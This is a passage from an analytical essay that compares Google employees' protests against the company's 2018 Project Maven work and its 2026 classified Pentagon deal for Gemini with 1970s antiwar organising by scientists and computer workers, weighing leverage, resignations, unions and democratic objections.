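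OpenAI seems to have kept more control. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought its contract also gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though he warned that unpublished clauses might undo it. The deal had provoked employee protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the "sloppy" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The protests may therefore have improved the terms, even though the deal went ahead.

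Google defends its agreement partly by citing the work it expects the military to do with Gemini. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that a spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The company said it was selling access to its commercial models on standard industry terms and still opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Walker told staff in a memo that working with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or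 in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon would not let private companies have the final say over lawful uses.

The Pentagon's position rests on a reasonable principle, since voters can remove a government but not Google's management. It would be more convincing if Congress had passed laws on military AI. Google showed it could still turn work down in February, when it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But such a review requires a description of the project, and under the classified agreement Google may never learn what the military is using Gemini for.

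### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. The campaign began in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people during immigration operations and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. It soon widened to include the Pentagon's demands. Turner thought Google could ignore petitions and even the loss of 100 ordinary engineers, but not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. The most important of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

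In late February Turner wrote a petition to Dean, and about 250 people from DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. In March Dean and others at Google signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported on March 18, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after the Maven protests of 2018. The brief seems to have added to their fear that Google might back out again.

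Turner met Dean for lunch on March 17 and brought a 25-page proposal. It included contract language ruling out autonomous targeting without human control and called for a seven-member review body under the chief scientist. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have to disclose any override. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy managers. Their staff told Turner to expect no answer for months. Other managers had been insisting that Google would never accept the kind of deal it then signed. Turner learned of the signing late at night from a group chat.

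Outside experts gave Turner less help than academics had given the Maven campaign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. At a conference in Paris in February, he agreed to seek a statement from the association. The association promised its members a poll on the subject. According to Turner, it never held the poll or issued a statement.

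Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding restriction. This is only a guess, because Dean might have made the threat and failed, since Google also had to consider how Anthropic had been treated. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposal, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

### The open letter and the union

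On the day Google signed, employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Counts of its signatures that day ranged from more than 580 to more than 600. A week later the letter had about 1,000, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

The Maven letter had passed that number within a day and ended with about five times as many. The two letters would have drawn the same share of staff only if Google's workforce had shrunk by four fifths. The comparison is limited, though, because Google did not announce the deal internally, and the researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of it and some had not even heard of the letter. A low count also does not prove that employees approved of the deal. In March, more than 900 of them had signed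 a public pledge of solidarity with Anthropic, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate*. After years of layoffs in the industry, some employees probably also feared for their jobs more than the 2018 signers had.

In May, DeepMind employees in London tried a more formal route by asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They wanted the company to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind supported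 the bid, but did not say how many that was. Google answered that the process was at an early stage and that the staff as a whole had not voted.

### Resignations and the gagging clause

By August several employees had said publicly that they were resigning over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner published an account of leaving in July and knew of one other such case, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system. Mayrhofer, who was due to work out his notice between mid-June and August, wrote that management had "lost its moral compass".

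Dean also left in August, to start a company with three colleagues. Turner welcomed this as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public connected the departure with the Pentagon. DeepMind was losing many researchers that summer for other reasons. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) about large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the attraction of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A count of protest resignations should include only the people who gave the contract as their reason.

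Sofia Liguori, one of them, was a research engineer at DeepMind in London, working on routing electricity more efficiently. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and urged her team to discuss Nimbus. A senior manager refused to put it on a meeting agenda, and she told Breese that the company deleted articles she had shared internally if they contained the word "genocide". She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

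When Liguori spoke to reporters, she defied a contract clause that barred her from criticising Google for life. She had expected that her activism might get her fired, but the risk of a lawsuit frightened her more. Other employees were already challenging the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of it and that some compared it with George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said that even if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

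In the first week of November, an executive told Google's UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring this about. Her influence is hard to separate from that of the staff who protested internally and the Washington Post, which had reported their complaints on November 3. But her public criticism forced Google to decide whether to sue a former employee for objecting to its military work. The Pentagon agreement stayed in force. Google did change new recruits' contracts, while researchers were still asking it to rewrite the old ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

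## How closely do the two movements match?

Most people who compare the two movements are activists. In *Lessons from the Long Sixties for Organizing in Tech*, published in the revived Science for the People magazine, Andrews and Upadhya described what tech workers could learn from radical engineers of the 1960s and 1970s. They found that in both periods American engineers were slow to act together as employees because they thought of themselves as professionals who solved problems individually. An article on the revived Science for the People website pointed out that the original magazine had discussed in 1984 what it meant for the military to pay for most AI research. Neither article mentions Project Maven.

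Historians of the original group do not seem to have compared it with the Maven protest in print. Sigrid Schmalzer and Kelly Moore explained the group's importance in Atlas Obscura's *Why a Radical 1970s Science Group Is More Relevant Than Ever* in January 2018, before the Maven letter circulated. Sarah Bridger's work on scientists and weapons dates from 2011.

### Computer People for Peace

The closest link between the movements is Computer People for Peace (CPP), an antiwar group of computer workers that began in New York in 1968 or 1969. It had about 200 members, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*. Most were programmers at different companies. *Computer People for Peace*, a blog post about the group's newsletter, recounts that the group was first called Computer Professionals for Peace but dropped "Professionals" in October 1970 because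 members thought it "smacked of elitism".

In 1969 the group petitioned the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, to take a political position. The petition, quoted in *Mainframe, Interrupted* (Kagan, 2019), opposed the Vietnam War, discrimination in the computer field and "mass data banks" that threatened privacy. Schwartz had asked the physicists only for the right to vote on such questions. Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by tech workers, records that New York members collected 320 signatures on petitions against the military's use of technology, but it is unclear whether the ACM petition was one of those petitions.

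In May 1970 members took black balloons marked "Honeywell Kills" to a computer conference in Atlantic City, and police escorted them off the main floor. They chose Honeywell because war work made up 34% of its sales, according to Greenbaum, a programmer who helped found the group. At the ACM's own conference that September, SESPA members from Stanford joined them and called for a pledge not to work for firms with military contracts. In 2018 more than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other universities signed a similar pledge to refuse to help develop "technologies of war" and to avoid employers that did not reject such work, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*.

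CPP and SESPA also ran a literature table together at the 1972 Democratic convention in Miami. On the drive there, the CPP members argued that technology served imperialism by its nature, and that radicals should hold it back or wreck it until a revolution came. The SESPA members wanted radicals to keep using it. Cummings and Roth (1972), in *SESPA—CPP at the Democratic Convention*, attributed much of the disagreement to SESPA's base in universities and CPP's in corporations, although one SESPA member objected that the Washington chapter had hardly anyone from a university. Google's protesters were also corporate employees, but they were much less hostile to technology and wanted to keep building AI for non-military purposes.

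When CPP closed, it offered its mailing list to Science for the People. Greenbaum sees "remarkable similarities" between CPP's concerns and those of tech workers today, including military work, surveillance and the treatment of women. This is a participant's view, and similar concerns do not show that one movement grew out of the other. Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, traces the Google protests to more recent events: union campaigns by cafeteria staff and security guards, and Donald Trump's election in 2016.

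There is some personal continuity, though. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that CPP influenced some early members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that formed in 1981 and opposed military funding of AI. Lucy Suchman, who had been a director of its Palo Alto chapter, helped write the academics' 2018 letter supporting Google's employees.

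### Where the cases differ

| | Science for the People, around 1970 | Google employees, 2018 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Professional societies, universities, laboratories | Their own employer |
| Demand | A new place for science in society | An end to certain contracts and uses |
| Wider movement | Opposition to the Vietnam War | Opposition to Trump, later also protests over Gaza |
| Job security | Tenure for some, rising unemployment for others | Strong in 2018, weaker by 2026 |
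| Secrecy | Classified research and secret advice | A quiet contract in 2018, classified use in 2026 |
| Technology | Mainly weapons and their components | Drone-image analysis, then general-purpose models |

Google's employees had the better target, because their company could end its part in Maven by letting a contract expire, whereas the American Physical Society had no power to cancel a weapon. The employees' demand was also easier to meet. In their 2018 letter, they asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google agreed to leave Maven and adopted a weaker policy, which it withdrew in 2025.

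Science for the People's members would probably have expected Google's return to Pentagon work. Moore told Atlas Obscura that they rejected the idea of the scientist as "merely a technician that someone else used" and asked who profited from research. In their view, a company that sells computing would return to the Pentagon as long as the Pentagon was buying. But Science for the People never found a way to change those incentives either.

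Both movements drew strength from wider protests. Greenbaum told Kagan that many young men in her division at IBM had draft deferments for working there, so the war affected them directly. Google's employees faced no draft, but they had been mobilising against Trump's immigration policies, and in December 2016 nearly 3,000 people in the industry pledged not to build a database that identified people by religion, race or national origin. An organiser of the campaign against Maven told Tarnoff that it was that pledge "in action".

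Secrecy was a smaller obstacle in 2018 than in Schwartz's time or in 2026. Google had kept the Maven contract quiet, but its employees could find out about the project and discuss it. In 2026 the Pentagon was going to use Gemini on classified networks, where even Google might not know what it was being used for. This was closer to the situation of Schwartz, whose Air Force contract officer would not say what the research was for.

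The technology had changed as well. An engineer in 1970 could refuse to work on a missile's guidance system, and someone who joined an arms manufacturer knew what the company made. *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that AI had blurred the definition of a weapon and of a weapons maker. Employees could still decline to work on Maven because it was a distinct project, but Gemini is one model with many uses, so anyone who improves it may also be improving what the military uses. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. Science for the People had similarly argued that discovery and application in physics could no longer be told apart, an argument that fits Gemini better than Maven.

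### Why leverage fell after 2018

Google's engineers were expensive to hire and train in 2018, and could easily find other jobs. Tarnoff argues that they could therefore put pressure on managers without a strike, by making their unhappiness known, because managers feared losing staff and failing to attract new ones. Employees made the same threat in the Maven letter, warning that the project would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). They also organised through Google's thousands of internal mailing lists, its own social network and a site for sharing jokes and memes.

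Much of this was gone by 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. In April 2024 it fired 28 workers over a protest against its Israeli contract (Fortune, 2024). American labour law protects collective action over working conditions, but it is less clear whether that protection covers objections to how customers use a product.

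Google's competitors had changed too. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted the Pentagon's terms, as OpenAI and xAI had. Google could therefore argue that it was only following the industry, and an engineer who left in protest had fewer large AI companies to join. Some contracts, such as Project Nimbus, also rule out shutting down the service, which limits what a protest can achieve.

Google employees signed petitions despite fearing for their jobs. In July 2026, 4,500 of them signed one asking for more protection against layoffs, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). That was over four times the number who had signed the Pentagon letter by early May. Employees may have cared more about layoffs, or felt safer signing a petition about their own working conditions. The union that organised the July petition may also have reached more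 people.

Scientists around 1970 lost their bargaining power faster. Unemployment among scientists and engineers reached 3% in January 1971, the highest rate since the government began counting in 1958, according to Physics Today's *Loans for out-of-work scientists proposed* (1971). Official figures for engineers alone rose from 0.7% in 1967 to 2.9% in 1971, and Science for the People called even those figures fraudulently low. Lee Grodzins, the MIT physicist who had objected to the pledge, found that the number of employed physicists grew by about 1,200 in 1967 but by no more than 100 in 1970. That year about 1,700 experienced physicists with doctorates looked for jobs, and only about 900 found them.

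The causes were different, however. Time reported that the Pentagon's new contract awards fell from an annual rate of $42.3 billion in 1968 to $34.4 billion by June 1970. According to Fischer and Offe's *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers* (1970), 63% of American scientists and engineers had worked directly or indirectly for the military in 1969. The cuts the antiwar movement wanted were therefore putting its potential members out of work. Google's engineers do not have this problem, because most of their jobs do not depend on the Pentagon. The most sought-after AI researchers also kept their bargaining power through 2026, when rival companies were offering them large sums to move.

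### Leaving or staying to organise

Fox and Schwartz had argued over whether scientists should refuse war work or organise where they worked. Greenbaum tried organising, and she and other CPP members wanted a union of programmers and machine operators that could shut down computing across the economy. The operators, many of them Black men without degrees, were interested, but most of the programmers were not. The programmers were better paid and thought of themselves as professionals. Greenbaum remembered making progress only at New York University and one city agency.

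A New York campaign for a computer union in 1970 and 1971, probably the same one, ended after a year. Its organisers concluded that technical workers could do meaningful work only by leaving the industry. Andrews and Upadhya side with a critic in the old magazine who thought this conclusion was wrong and that the organisers should have started from the workers' existing grievances.

Staying could also make it hard to find work. When Greenbaum looked for a job again, a recruiter met her secretly at a public library and told her that the FBI was after her and that she would have to change her name. She changed it, and in 1973 found a job teaching at a community college. She says that some other members could not work for several years.

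At Google in 2018, resignations and organising reinforced each other. Several people left while thousands stayed and signed the letter, and managers still had time to change their minds. The people who resigned over the Pentagon agreement in 2026 left after Google had signed it, so they could only discourage the next deal. Resigning is also easier when other work is available. In the early 1980s, some computer scientists avoided military funding by working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and a Boston group helped people find jobs outside defence.

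### Advice from inside and pressure from outside

JASON's physicists could not control how the Pentagon used their electronic barrier, and Turner's proposals did not change Google's contract. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a discussion of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, gives another reason to be wary of inside advice. In Wilson's account, Cold War experts gained money and influence by advising the government and publicly campaigning for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Matias sees a parallel in technologists who now argue that only more development of dangerous systems can protect society.

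But advisers who protest publicly may lose their access. According to Bridger, President Nixon dismantled the White House science advisory system, which dated from Eisenhower's presidency, after some leading scientists turned openly against the government during the Vietnam War. If advisers like Dyson did restrain the military, the end of that system was a loss.

Google's employees got further when they combined the two approaches. Private complaints about Maven had no effect until thousands of people signed the letter. Turner had a much more detailed plan in 2026 but far less pressure behind it. The same plan might have done better in the spring of 2018, when Google needed a way to end the dispute.

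### The case for a radical flank

In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025), Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Alberta, argues that tech workers need a radical flank, a more confrontational wing that makes the moderates' demands easier to accept. Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers for protests and other political actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. The search returned 11,859 articles published up to March 22, 2025. Abdalla and a second reader narrowed these to 154 relevant articles, which reported 153 actions.

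The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Of the 153 actions, 43 were about working conditions, the most common cause. Another 22 were about war or Palestine, with more than twice as many about Palestine as about war in general. At most seven were therefore general protests against military work, which is a small basis for conclusions about campaigns like Maven.

Newspapers are also an uneven record. Abdalla acknowledges that the fall after the peak could have happened either because protesters were treated more harshly or because editors lost interest. Reporters may never have heard about quiet objections that worked, and workers at other companies may behave differently.

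In the other main part of the study, Abdalla asked current and recent employees who had taken part in activism to compare the risks and impact of different actions. Only five completed a full set of comparisons. Their rankings were highly consistent, but they measure what activists believe works, not whether confrontation helped moderates win anything.

The physicists' history gives the idea some support. The American Physical Society accepted a Forum on Physics and Society after the disruptions of 1969, and Martin Perl, who had left the radicals, worked through it. But confrontation also drove away people like Perl and may have harmed others. In 1970, protesters occupied a computer centre at New York University and demanded $100,000 for the Black Panthers, the event Abdalla's title refers to. Greenbaum had tried to organise a union at the same centre, and she mentioned the occupation when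 explaining why she later struggled to find work. She did not know whether the FBI was interested in her because of the union, her group's support for a jailed Panther or something else.

Google's record gives less support to Abdalla's theory that a radical flank helps moderates. The Maven campaign won mainly through a letter, questions at meetings and resignations. The more moderate DeepMind letter of May 2024 came a month after Google fired the 28 protesters, so a radical flank had a good chance to help it. But Google dropped its pledge on weapons nine months later. One failure does not disprove the theory, particularly when Google's competitors were also moving towards military work.

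### Who gave the employees a say?

Robert Work, who started Project Maven as Deputy Defense Secretary, criticized the Google protesters in June 2018. He accepted that the system might lead to the military "taking a shot" but said that it could easily save lives, and that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". *How the Pentagon Is Trying to Shame Google and Googlers* (2018), a blog post defending the employees, quotes the remarks.

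There is also a democratic objection, which is that voters choose the government that buys weapons and nobody elected Google's engineers. The protesters did not speak for most of their colleagues, either. Nearly 5,000 people signed the Maven letter, and Google had about 102,000 full-time employees in March 2019, according to a document that Tarnoff cites. The scientists also did not speak for most of their colleagues. Members of the American Physical Society voted down Schwartz's amendment, and its Council kept the 1970 meeting in Chicago after polling them, as APS News records.

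The best reply is that refusing to build a weapon does not stop a government from buying one. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven after Google left. An elected government can decide what its military needs, but short of conscription it has no right to a particular engineer's labour. The protest also helped voters by drawing attention to a contract Google had tried to keep quiet.

This defends one company's employees better than it defends a boycott by the whole industry. In 2018 Microsoft employees opposed their company's bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. They answered the argument that a competitor would take the work by asking that competitor's workers to refuse too. If enough workers had agreed, a small group of specialists could have denied an elected government something it had decided to buy.

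In June 1970, more than 200 scientists and engineers from New York and New Jersey, including employees of IBM, General Electric and RCA, took their objections to Congress instead. They met about 20 senators and 40 representatives and urged them to cut off funds for the war (Fischer 1970, *200 Scientists and Engineers Descend Upon Washington*). Employees who refuse military work can also lobby Congress, which leaves the final decision with officials whom voters can remove.
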